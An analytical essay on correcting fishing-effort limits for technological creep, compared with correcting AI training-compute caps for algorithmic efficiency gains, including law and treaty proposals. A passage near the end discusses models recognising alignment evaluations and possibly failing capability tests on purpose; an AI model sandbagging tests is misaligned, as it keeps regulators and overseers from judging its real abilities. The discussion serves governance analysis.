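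An owner with 406 active units lost 125 of them. Replacing them at the 1993 market price would have cost about $290,000. Owners who could not afford that sometimes fitted an engine with a lower official rating, which freed up units without necessarily reducing actual power. A sudden cut gives people a strong reason to look for weaknesses in how the unit is defined.

These measures succeeded in reducing capacity. The number of units fell by 58% between 1985 and 1993, enough to offset 29 years of creep at 3% a year. Jarrett considers this one of the largest and most successful reductions of a fishing fleet anywhere. The average boat went from a loss of about 57,000 dollars in 1989–90 to a profit of about 139,000 in 1993–94, although total catches did not increase. The owners who stayed had repaid the loan through their levies, but they also had fewer competitors. There were an estimated 800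 to 1,000 fewer crew jobs by 2000 than in 1985.

But the rules did not keep reducing the number of units afterwards, so the reduction was not a creep correction. The number stayed at 53,844 until the fishery switched to gear rights in 2000. Creep continued in the meantime, and the fleet again took too many tiger prawns.

### A limit on tuna fishing that has not moved

The island countries that run the Vessel Day Scheme for Pacific tuna boats chose to watch for creep and decide later how to respond. Their rules require a yearly briefing on creep but do not specify how much creep would justify a cut or how large the cut should be.

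The number of days has hardly changed. The countries agreed to hold fishing at its 2010 level, which scientists estimated at 44,033 days. In *Purse Seine VDS TAE for 2021-23* (2020), officials for the Parties to the Palau Arrangement, the treaty behind the scheme, recommended keeping that number for 2021 and provisionally for the two years after. Scientists had by then revised their estimate for 2010 to 44,150 days, but the lower figure was already part of a wider Pacific agreement.

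Officials had seen signs of creep, though apparently at very low levels. They decided the best way to deal with it was a harvest control rule, a formula agreed in advance that sets the amount of fishing according to the state of the stock. Such a rule would respond to creep through its effect on the fish. But by 2020 progress had stalled, because a new assessment model had made the old target for skipjack tuna unsuitable and the members of the regional fisheries commission could not agree on another. The commission has since adopted a procedure for skipjack, and Hamer and Teears suggest reconsidering the content of the yearly briefing in light of its role in setting effort limits.

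Waiting may have been the right decision. Until recently, one indicator suggested creep of 2% a year. If the countries had corrected for that rate, the limit for 2020 would have been about 36,100 days, a cut of 18%. But most of that creep disappeared from the data when scientists reassessed the stock in 2025.

The cut would also have cost the countries roughly 80 to 105 million US dollars a year, since it would have removed 7,900 days and the Parties to the Palau Arrangement valued 3,000 to 4,000 days at about 40 million. The actual loss would probably have been smaller, because scarcer days sell for more. It would still have mattered a lot to governments that depend on this income. According to FAO's *Adaptive management of fisheries in response to climate change* (2021), fishing fees made up between 28% and 98% of government revenue in six of the nine participating countries and territories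 in 2016.

The Parties to the Palau Arrangement concluded that since 2015 the price of a day had restrained fishing more than the number of days had. Boats used only 82% of the available days in 2019. But the price gives only limited protection against creep. As boats become more effective, each day is worth more to their owners, who will want to buy more days unless the price rises too.

### Cuts in the western Mediterranean

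The European Union has cut fishing days much more sharply in the western Mediterranean, where trawlers from Spain, France and Italy had overfished hake and several other species. A 2019 regulation required a 10% cut in 2020 from the average number of days fished between 2015 and 2017, and allowed a further cut of up to 30% by 2024. It also limited trawlers to five days a week and normally 15 hours a day, so they couldn't easily make up for lost days by fishing longer hours.

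These percentages include no separate allowance for creep. If each day became 2% more effective every year from 2016 to 2024, a 40% cut in days would have reduced effective effort by only

1 − 0.6 × 1.02^8 ≈ 30%

With creep at 3%, the reduction would have been about 24%.

The plan responds to creep indirectly, because its real target is fishing mortality (qE), which scientists estimate from the fish themselves. If boats become more effective, mortality stays high and the scientists advise further cuts, so managers do not need to know the rate of creep. But they find out about creep only after the boats have caught the extra fish, and ministers still have to agree to the cuts.

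For 2025 the European Commission proposed cutting trawling days by 79%, but ministers agreed on 66% and let boats earn days back by taking steps to protect fish, such as using nets with a larger mesh that lets young fish escape. They kept this arrangement for 2026.

Earning days back is a creep correction in reverse, since a boat gets more days if each day does less harm. The rule has to set how many extra days a change in mesh size earns, and that number could be wrong, as Australia's allowance for four nets probably was. If a new net spares fewer young fish than the ministers assumed, the extra days will increase the damage.

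### Choices for a drafter

A drafter has to decide where the rate comes from. A fixed rate is predictable and takes effect without another study, but Queensland's was about three times too high. A measured rate is likely to be closer, but it arrives late. It seems sensible to write a default rate into the law and replace it whenever a better estimate is available. The new estimate should then apply to past years as well:

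limit = E0 / [(1 + g1) × (1 + g2) × … × (1 + gt)]

where g1, g2 and so on are the best current estimates for each year. Suppose managers assume 1% for five years and then learn that creep was 3%. If they change the rate only for the future, effective effort stays 10% too high indefinitely.

Another choice is whether the cut happens automatically or at officials' discretion. Discretion saved the Pacific islands from making a cut that later evidence would not have supported. But it also makes it easy to do nothing, especially for a government that earns money from every fishing day. One compromise is a cut that happens every year unless officials publish their reasons for stopping it. The reef cap's cuts would continue only if renewed, so they ended when the agreement ran out. Limits on the size of each cut, like those in Queensland's law, would reassure owners that one unusual estimate could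 not put them out of business.

A correction also has to settle which boats lose fishing days. A 1% cut spread across the whole Queensland fleet would have taken about 51 units a year from the average licence, or a little more than one day of fishing. Some owners had to surrender far more than that when they replaced a boat. Still, an equal cut is hard on owners who have not bought new equipment, and it gives them a reason to buy some, so the correction could itself cause more creep. It would be fairer to cut each boat's units according to its own improvements, but nobody can inspect a skipper's skill or keep track of every new net. The best approach is probably to take units from individual boats for changes that are easy to measure, as Queensland did with hull size, and to spread the rest of the cut across the fleet.

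A regulator can also keep the number of units the same and reduce what each one allows, as Australia does with gear rights. Queensland could have raised the number of effort units needed for a day's fishing, but the law used whole numbers, so the units were too coarse for a small correction. A boat that used 33 units a day would have needed 33.33 after a 1% increase.

Compensation makes more sense for a large one-off reduction than for a creep correction. If the rate is right, a creep correction leaves the fleet as a whole able to catch as much as before, so there is less of a loss to compensate. Paying for it would also mean buying back the same fishing power over and over. Buying 3% of the Northern Prawn Fishery's units would have cost about 3.7 million Australian dollars at the lowest market price in 1993 and 10.5 million at the price in 2000. Under Australian law, the government may owe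 compensation if it takes fishing rights on unjust terms. A drafter can reduce that risk by stating from the start that each unit will allow a little less fishing every year, so that buyers can factor this into the price.

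## Deciding whether to limit the catch instead

An effort limit stays effective only if managers can estimate creep well and officials are willing to cut fishing days year after year. A catch quota avoids much of this work because it fixes the number of tonnes that boats may land, however quickly they catch them. Two Australian fisheries that had limited effort for decades considered switching to quotas at about the same time. Western Australia's rock lobster fishery made the switch from 2009–10. The Northern Prawn Fishery also planned to, but its managers decided against it in 2013.

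### What a quota does about creep

In the earlier example, the stock was 10,000 tonnes and one boat removed a thousandth of it a day. After a one-third gain in catchability (q), 100 boat-days caught about 1,330 tonnes instead of 1,000. Under a quota of 1,000 tonnes, the same gain lets the fleet finish in 75 boat-days instead of 100. Owners save fuel and wages, and the stock is no worse off.

But a quota removes the reward for speed only if each owner has a share of it. If the whole fleet draws on a single quota and fishing stops when it runs out, the fastest boats catch the most. Most governments that want to prevent this race do so by issuing individual transferable quotas, which give each owner a fixed share of the total to catch or sell.

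Creep can also affect the quota, because managers often judge the size of the stock from catch rates. Suppose they want the fleet to take a tenth of the stock each year, and they estimate the stock at 10,000 tonnes when a boat catches 10 tonnes a day. After ten years of 3% annual creep, the boat catches 13.4 tonnes a day from the same stock. Managers who ignore creep will estimate the stock at 13,400 tonnes and set a quota of 1,340 tonnes, which is 13.4% of the actual stock. The fleet would have taken the same share under a limit of 100 boat-days that was not corrected for creep.

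In practice, the error is usually smaller because scientists have other evidence. *Western Rock Lobster Fishery Harvest Strategy and Decision Rules Framework Proposals* (Donohue, Caputi and colleagues, 2010) describes two indices of the lobster breeding stock. Scientists have to adjust the first, which comes from monitoring on commercial boats, for fishing efficiency, but not the second, which comes from a yearly survey. A fishery with only the first kind of index still has to measure creep after it adopts quotas.

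Switching to quotas can also make catch rates misleading. Lobster fishing efficiency fell by around 30% when quotas began, so a low catch per pot could have falsely suggested a shortage of lobsters. De Lestang, Hoenig and How report that the switch made it difficult to assess the stock from fishery data. They instead used data from more than 60,000 lobsters that had been tagged and released. The proportion of tags that fishers return, after allowing for tags that fall off or go unreported, gives an estimate of the share of the stock they catch. This estimate does not depend on how many pots they use.

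### Why the lobster fishery changed

Western Australia has restricted the number of rock lobster licences since 1963, and for more than 20 years owners could trade the right to use pots. By the mid-2000s they faced rising costs and falling prices. The long shortage of young lobsters followed. Scientists anticipated it because they count newly settled lobsters every month on artificial collectors along the coast. The counts for 2008/09 and 2009/10 were the lowest in 40 years.

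Economists and biologists had meanwhile estimated how much fishing would be most profitable. Caputi, de Lestang and colleagues (2014), in *Decision-support tools for economic optimization of Western Rock Lobster fishery*, found that cutting effort by 50% to 70% from its 2007/08 level would maximize total profit between 2008/09 and 2013/14, raising profits by an average of more than 40 million Australian dollars a year. Using fewer pots would reduce the fleet's costs, and each pot would catch more because more lobsters would be left.

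The result did not depend much on the assumed prices and costs. If costs were 20% higher and prices 20% lower, the best cut was 60% to 80%. If both moved the other way, it was 40% to 60%. But the estimate assumed that owners would retire boats in proportion to the cut in effort. They retired fewer at first, so costs fell by about 20% less than predicted.

The state made cuts of about this size to protect the breeding stock, which let Caputi and colleagues compare the prediction with what happened.

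| Season | Main control | Effort compared with 2007/08 | Catch per pot lift | Estimated extra profit (A$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007/08 | Effort | – | 1.1 kg | – |
| 2008/09 | Effort | −44% | 1.7 kg | 13 million |
| 2009/10 | Effort, with a shared catch limit | −73% | 2.7 kg | 49 million |
| 2010/11 | Individual catch limits | −71% | 2.3 kg | More than 60 million |

The last column compares each season with an estimate of what the fleet would have earned at the 2007/08 level of effort. Most of the gain came before individual catch limits began, so it was mainly due to fishing less. Caputi and colleagues accept that limiting either effort or catch can produce this gain.

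The shared catch limit of 2009/10 was partly why individual quotas were proposed. Officials checked the catch every week and planned to close zones on some days if it ran ahead of target. In April 2010 the trade news site FiskerForum reported that the fisheries minister, Norman Moore, blamed this system for a "race to catch" among fishers. Moore also said most of the industry wanted quotas, citing a ballot with overwhelming support.

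Individual limits let crews choose when to fish, so they could wait for high prices, and the state lengthened the season until it covered the whole year. The first quota was 5,500 tonnes, about half the average catch of the previous decade, but fishers got better prices for what they landed. Quotas also made some older rules unnecessary. Penn, Caputi and de Lestang (2015), in *A review of lobster fishery management*, judge that the effort system had coped well with the shortage of young lobsters, but only through highly complex rules. WAFIC's *West Coast Rock Lobster Fishery*, a history by the state's fishing industry council, dates the end of the transition to early 2013.

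Officials adopted quotas mainly because lobsters were scarce and they saw a chance to make the fishery more profitable. Quotas also ended the direct effect of creep, which had been about 3% a year in deep water.

### Why the prawn fishery did not

In 2005 the Australian government directed the fisheries it manages to move to individual quotas by 2010. The prawn industry agreed to pursue quotas in return for help with restructuring, and received about 68 million dollars. The move was delayed, but as late as September 2012, *A Retrospective Evaluation of Sustainable Yields for Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery* (Wang and Wang, 2012) said that quotas would begin that year.

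Economists had found in favour of the change. Sustainable Environment Group's *A Cost Benefit Analysis of Alternative Management Options* (2009) compared quotas with an improved version of the existing effort limits over 50 years. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates of the net benefit, as a present value at a 3% discount rate.

| Prawns under quota | Lowest estimate (A$) | Highest estimate (A$) |
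|---|---|---|
| Tiger and banana | 3.3 million | 98.3 million |
| Tiger only | −10.7 million | 12.4 million |
| Banana only | 11.7 million | 85.0 million |

Much of the expected benefit came from efficient boats buying quota from inefficient ones. The banana prawn fleet had more to gain because its boats caught on average about 70% of what the best methods would have allowed, compared with 88% for tiger prawns. Sustainable Environment Group could not quantify the cost of effort creep and left it out, so its estimates may understate the advantage of quotas.

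Still, in August 2013 the regulator, AFMA, decided to keep limiting effort. AFMA's *Northern Prawn Fishery Harvest Strategy 2024* (2024) says the main reason was that quotas were hard to set for common banana prawns, whose numbers vary so much that a wrong quota could cause large losses in some years. The lifespan of prawns was part of the problem. VASEP's *Australia's prawn industry applauds decision to scrap quota system management plan* reports that Nick Rayns, AFMA's head of fisheries, pointed out that the agency manages species ranging from prawns that live for a year to fish that live for a century. The industry, which had come to regard the quota plan as unworkable, welcomed the decision.

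The official reason is a good one. Misjudging the size of the stock does more harm under a quota, while misjudging q does more harm under an effort limit. For similar reasons, Sustainable Environment Group prefers effort limits where the environment makes a stock unpredictable, and quotas where the catch from a day's fishing is more uncertain.

Banana prawn catches are very unpredictable. AFMA reports catches of 4,100 tonnes in 2022, 6,896 in 2023 and 3,875 in 2024. A quota equal to the previous year's catch would have left almost 2,800 tonnes in the sea in 2023, and few of those prawns would have survived to be caught the next year. In 2024 the quota would have been 3,000 tonnes more than the fleet caught, so it would not have limited the catch. Creep of 3% a year would take nearly 18 years to raise the catch by as much as it rose between 2022 and 2023.

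Effort limits cope better with such swings. Dichmont, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *From input to output controls in a short-lived species*, used a computer model of the fishery to test ways of setting quotas. They note that effort limits, unlike quotas, tend to adjust by themselves when managers mispredict the number of young prawns. But their quota rules also rebuilt a depleted stock in the simulations, so the objection to quotas was more about lost income than danger to the prawns.

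A survey before each prawn season could help, as the collectors do for lobsters, but prawn managers have only a few weeks or months to act on a bad count, compared with three or four years for lobster managers. In 2009 it was also unclear how well the survey could predict an exceptional year, because most surveys had been done in average years.

The 2009 economic study had a weakness here as well. It expected a cautious quota to pay off in average years, when the catch was between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes, and to lose money in years above 5,000. In all four years from 2021 to 2024, the catch was above 3,500 tonnes. (AFMA's totals include a second, less common species of banana prawn, so the lowest of these years may have been within the range.)

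Tiger prawns are a better candidate for quotas. Their catch stayed between 918 and 1,242 tonnes over the same four years, and Sustainable Environment Group expected quotas to make profits both higher and steadier. But the expected gain was small. If observers had to permanently cover 15% of the fishing to check for discards, quotas for tiger prawns alone would cost more than they were worth.

### Keeping the effort limit

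AFMA did change the effort system. In the banana prawn season, managers now compare the fleet's average daily catch with a trigger. They use current prices and costs to set the trigger at about the level where fishing stops being profitable. If the average catch falls below the trigger in a checking period, they close the western part of the fishery and ban daytime trawling in the rest. The tiger prawn season ends early if catches fall below 350 kilograms a day.

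The banana prawn trigger may not do much by itself. *Catch-rate triggers as a fisheries management tool for short lived species* (Pascoe, Hutton and colleagues, 2024) found that most boats leave before the catch falls to the trigger level, because their owners can already see that staying no longer pays, and it describes the trigger as a safety net. Annie Jarrett, one of the study's authors, was the industry's spokesperson when AFMA rejected quotas, but the finding about when boats leave is easy to check against fishing records.

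A trigger based on catch per day is also vulnerable to creep. After ten years of 3% annual creep, a boat can catch 350 kilograms a day with 26% fewer prawns on the ground, so the season would close later than managers intended. They can prevent this by raising the trigger as boats improve. For tiger prawns, they have another safeguard in resetting total effort using a stock assessment that draws on independent surveys as well as the fleet's catches.

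Creep matters in a different way when boats already catch most of the stock. Sustainable Environment Group cites research which found that the fleet takes about 85% of the banana prawns each year. If prawns die only from fishing, the share that boats catch in a season is

1 − e^(−qE)

Catching 85% of the prawns implies that qE is about 1.9. If creep raises qE by 34%, to about 2.5, boats catch 92%. The catch grows by only 8%, but the number of survivors falls by almost half. A slow-breeding fish probably could not withstand this, but banana prawns may be able to, since Pascoe and colleagues note that a small number of spawning adults can produce a large stock the following year.

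In *Australian fisheries economic indicators report 2015*, the government economists Bath and Green (2016) accept the compromise. They recognise that quotas would avoid creep but are hard to set for banana prawns, and they conclude that managers who keep effort limits must monitor fishing power. AFMA therefore still had to measure creep, but it judged that errors in q would be easier to tolerate than errors in a yearly quota. That seems right for banana prawns, provided someone keeps correcting for creep. Without correction, errors in q build up in one direction, while good and bad prawn years partly cancel out.

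### Discards, false reports and the cost of checking

A quota also depends on honest catch reports. A skipper gains little by hiding prawns from the regulator under an effort limit, but under a quota, the owner does not need to buy quota for any catch that goes unreported. False reports also distort the data that scientists use to set the next quota. Effort limits are open to false reporting too, as the Pacific tuna crews showed by logging searching time as transit, but a satellite tracker can show where a boat went more easily than how much it caught.

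Quotas also give crews a reason to throw away part of their catch. A crew with 10 tonnes of quota left earns more by filling it with large, valuable animals and dumping the rest, which is known as high-grading. Lobster fishers under individual limits did become choosier, keeping the sizes that sold best. This probably did limited harm, because a lobster caught in a pot can often go back into the sea alive, but few prawns would survive being trawled and sorted on deck.

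Catching several species together makes discarding more likely. Once a boat has used its quota for one kind of prawn, it has to stop fishing or throw that kind overboard. The lobster fishery targets one species, while the prawn fishery catches nine kinds of prawn. The lobster catch is also easier to count. WAFIC lists five main lobster processing plants (though it gives the total as four), three of them around Perth, whereas prawn trawlers freeze their catch on board and periodically transfer it to larger ships at sea.

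Putting observers on boats is one answer, but it is expensive. Quotas for both tiger and banana prawns would have added 11.7 million dollars to management and research costs over 50 years if observers covered 2% of the fishing, and 37.8 million if they covered 15%. In the least favourable case that Sustainable Environment Group considered, the higher cost reduced the benefit from 41.1 million dollars to 3.3 million.

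### Limiting what an AI model can do

The counterpart of a catch quota in AI would be a limit on capability, such as a government ban on models that score above a certain level on tests of breaking into computer networks. Such a limit would not weaken as compute efficiency rises. A developer whose methods became twice as efficient would reach the prohibited level with half the compute, just as a better boat reaches its quota sooner.

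Enforcing a limit on what AI models can do would be harder than weighing fish. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers did not find how to bring it out. A developer close to the limit would have little reason to look harder, much as a skipper close to the quota has little reason to report every box. A model can also become more capable after it passes the test, if someone gives it better tools or more computation to work with.

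Some recent models have also written during alignment evaluations that they suspected they were being tested. These evaluations examine how a model behaves rather than the most it can do, and a model may recognise a test without deliberately failing it. But a regulator who relies on test scores would need some way to rule out deliberate failure.

A developer may also discover that a model is over the capability limit only after training it, whereas a fishing crew can weigh its catch as it goes and stop at the quota. Testing at intervals during training would help, as weekly catch checks did in lobster fishing. A regulator could also combine capability tests with a compute cap, so that if one failed, the other would still give some protection. The cap would still need correcting as compute efficiency improved.

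## Setting a correction for a compute cap

A regulator could correct a compute cap in the same way as a limit on fishing days, by dividing the original limit by (1 + g)^t. But g is about 3% a year for a fishing fleet, while plausible figures for AI training range from a twofold to a fiftyfold gain each year. With gains that fast, a wrong rate or a late review does far more damage than in a fishery.

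### Revision clauses in current law

The AI laws now in force in the European Union and California use compute only to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

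Article 51 of the Act lets the Commission change this threshold for reasons that include better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities, and it may need to. If compute efficiency has tripled every year since the Act entered into force in August 2024, matching the capabilities of a 10^25 FLOP model from that time would now take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If efficiency has grown tenfold each year, it would take about 5 × 10^22.

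California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Every year from the start of 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definition so that it still covers models at the frontier of development.

A legislature that wants to cover only the leading developers will probably have to keep raising the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have probably already passed 10^26 FLOP. A cap meant to keep a capability out of reach has to come down instead, so its drafters can't simply copy these clauses.

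### Proposals for a cap

The strictest of the four proposed caps in the table below comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would allow training runs a thousand times larger, but also cap processing speed and so limit how fast anyone can run a finished model. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the figures for all four proposals.

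| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Processing speed (FLOP/s) | Above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | – | Extra duties |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | – | Extra duties |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | – | Prohibited |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | – | Prohibited |
| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) | 10^27 | 10^19 | Prohibited |
| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | 10^27 | 10^20 | Prohibited |

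Most of these proposals add a lower tier in which developers need permission or face monitoring. Aguirre would require a licence starting at 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's draft would require on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP.

MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is lower than what some developers have already used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI chose a low number partly because it expects better algorithms and data to make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable by the time any treaty takes effect.

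After that, the draft relies on officials to lower the cap. A technical body can propose changes, and its head can make an urgent one immediately. But an urgent change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto that approval. An urgent cut would therefore end by default, as the cuts to Queensland's reef cap did. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes an earlier treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil, under which members would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. An annual meeting would be frequent for a fishery but may be too slow for compute.

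### How fast training becomes more efficient

The best-documented estimate is a little under threefold a year. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over a year, that is a gain of

2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7

with a range of about 1.8 to 6.4. MIRI's draft rounds it to three.

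This figure has two weaknesses as a basis for a cap today. It covers only the period up to 2023, and it leaves out most post-training, the further training that teaches a general language model to reason through problems or follow instructions. A cap would count the compute used for post-training, so its correction should also count the gains from it.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that gives its author's own view, tries to include them. The author's best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The author acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Published estimates, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some are based on only a handful of models. Others assume that every developer has equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false, and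 dropping that assumption could change the result by close to a factor of ten.

The essay compares two OpenAI models that used about the same amount of training compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model scores much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Estimates of how much more compute the older methods would have needed to reach that score imply that training efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

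The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each level of capability. That minimum fell by a weighted average of about sixtyfold a year, halving roughly every two months.

Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation. The Epoch AI essay gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute.

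For a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, the catch-up rate probably applies at first, because developers have already trained models well above those limits and could use them as teachers for smaller ones. The gains might slow later, since nobody could legally train a larger teacher.

Tenfold a year seems the best single figure for a cap on training. It is newer than Ho and colleagues' estimate, includes more of what the cap would count, and falls between their result and MIRI's. But it is one researcher's judgement, so threefold is worth keeping as a cautious alternative.

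### How fast running a model becomes more efficient

A cap on processing speed needs its own correction rate, because a better training method does not necessarily reduce the computation needed to run a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price customers pay to reach a given score on standard tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and stronger competition, which don't change what one operation can achieve.

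To remove those effects, the study includes only open models, which any company can download and sell access to, and then adjusts for hardware prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the result for a test of graduate-level science questions as 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Tadepalli considers this the right quantity to measure but cautions that it comes from a few open models over a short period.

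Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is roughly the combined rated speed of 100,000 H100s. To offset a 3.2-fold annual gain, the cap would have to fall by 69% a year, and after five years it would allow about 300 of the same chips. Correcting for the low end of the range would leave almost 12,000, and correcting for the high end would leave only seven.

### The correction beside a fishery's

The table compares a corrected cap on training compute with a corrected limit on fishing days, using the average creep of 3.2% a year that Eigaard and colleagues found across many fisheries.

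| | Fishing, 3.2% a year | Training, threefold | Training, tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut needed each year | 3.1% | 67% | 90% |
| Time for the limit to halve | 22 years | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Growth in effective effort or compute if review is three years late | 10% | 27-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Share of the original limit left after five years | 85% | 0.4% | 0.001% |

A fishing fleet would take about 35 years to make the threefold gain that AI developers may make in one year, and 73 years to make a tenfold gain.

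The third row is the most worrying for a regulator. A fishery that reviews its limit every three years lets effective effort rise by about 10%, which most stocks can survive. To hold effective compute to the same 10%, a regulator would have to lower the cap about once a month at the threefold rate and about every two weeks at the tenfold rate, which is more often than any international council could negotiate.

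So the law would have to set the schedule in advance, with a formula that gives the cap for any date. Officials would then meet to change the rate or stop the cuts. The law would also have to specify which date counts for a training run, because a large run can last for months. At the tenfold rate, the cap would fall by more than half during a four-month run. The start date would be simplest, but it would give developers a reason to start early and run for as long as possible, so the law would also have to limit the length of a run.

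A yearly cut could also work if the regulator sets the cap low enough at the start of each year. At the tenfold rate, a cap that starts the year 3.2 times too strict would end it 3.2 times too loose.

Errors in the rate are harder to fix. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If a regulator corrects for threefold and Amodei is right, after five years the cap is too loose by a factor of

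(4 / 3)^5 ≈ 4.2

That disagreement is small for this literature. If the regulator corrects for tenfold progress a year, after five years the cap will be 3,125 times too loose if the true rate is fiftyfold, or 3,125 times too strict if it is twofold. Both of those rates are within the Epoch AI essay's 80% range. By comparison, in the earlier fishing example, assuming creep of 1% a year when it was really 3% left effective effort 22% too high after ten years.

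No regulator would leave the rate unchanged for five years with errors this large. But regulators can update it only after developers have trained enough new models to compare, and the figures now come from outside researchers who often have to guess how much compute a company used. MIRI's draft treaty would require developers to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute for every run above 10^22 FLOP, so officials would have much better records than researchers have today.

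### Evidence that the rate is changing

All of these schedules assume a constant rate, but the evaluation group METR has found signs that progress has sped up at Anthropic. METR produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after eleven weeks of work with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

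Scores on the main measurement, an index that combines many tests, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

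METR measured capability, not compute efficiency. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. If so, much of the change must come from doing more with each operation.

A rough conversion shows how much this could matter. Suppose the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, training compute grows fivefold a year, and efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. For the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 15^2, or 225-fold. With compute still growing fivefold, efficiency would have to grow

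225 / 5 = 45-fold

a year. With an acceleration of 1.4 instead of 2, the answer is about ninefold. These figures are probably too high for training efficiency alone, since some of the improvement may come from models that spend longer on each answer. Still, a schedule that assumed threefold could become badly outdated within a year.

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The rate could therefore keep rising, because more efficient AI can do more of the research that makes AI efficient. Tadepalli modelled this process with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers. In the central case, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient at the work it can already do. Any figure above two would keep the supply of AI research accelerating, provided AI also learns to do new kinds of research quickly enough.

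Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. Almost half of that uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency gains alone. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for training runs and experiments, which a cap might make scarce. Still, if acceleration is a serious possibility, the rule should let officials raise the assumed rate quickly, without waiting for years of data.

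### Gains that one rate leaves out

Just as a trawler's owner can fit new equipment long after an inspector has measured the hull, a developer can improve a model after training it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains" and describe several kinds.

One way to improve a trained model's performance is to use more compute for each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that lets a small open model, Qwen3-4B, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Another way is to build a system around the model. Google's Big Sleep gives a language model tools for reading and debugging code, and was the first such system to discover a previously unknown security flaw. A government could also give a model classified data or other resources that its developer never had. According to one study that Goemans and colleagues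 cite, specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

None of this counts towards a cap on training, and some of it is cheap. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed for each answer tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much in training. If the exchange also works in reverse, a developer could make up for a tenfold cut in the cap by using roughly three to ten times as much compute on each answer. That would cancel a year's correction at the tenfold rate. It would also make the model more expensive to use, so it would matter most to someone who needs a few very good answers. A cap on processing speed would limit this gain, but it would do little about better tools or data.

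The rate also depends on the task. Tadepalli reports that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, before any adjustment for hardware or competition. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2. That test allows models only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained their models for those conditions. A regulator worried about cyberattacks should measure efficiency on hacking tasks, because an average over many tests could be far too low or too high for those tasks.

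The correction also has to account for scale, or it could easily be too severe. In tests described in the Epoch AI essay, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the design it replaced at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. So when developers increased their compute, they also got more out of an invention they already had, and researchers counted this as new progress.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade for the largest models, or 2.3-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the ten-year gain may have been 20-fold, or 35% a year. Innovations that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year by Tadepalli's calculation, which is not far above the fastest technological creep in fishing.

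*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of software progress come from a period when compute was growing rapidly, so they may credit software with gains that only more compute made possible. A cap would stop that growth, so efficiency might improve much more slowly than it has so far, even if scarcity made developers try harder.

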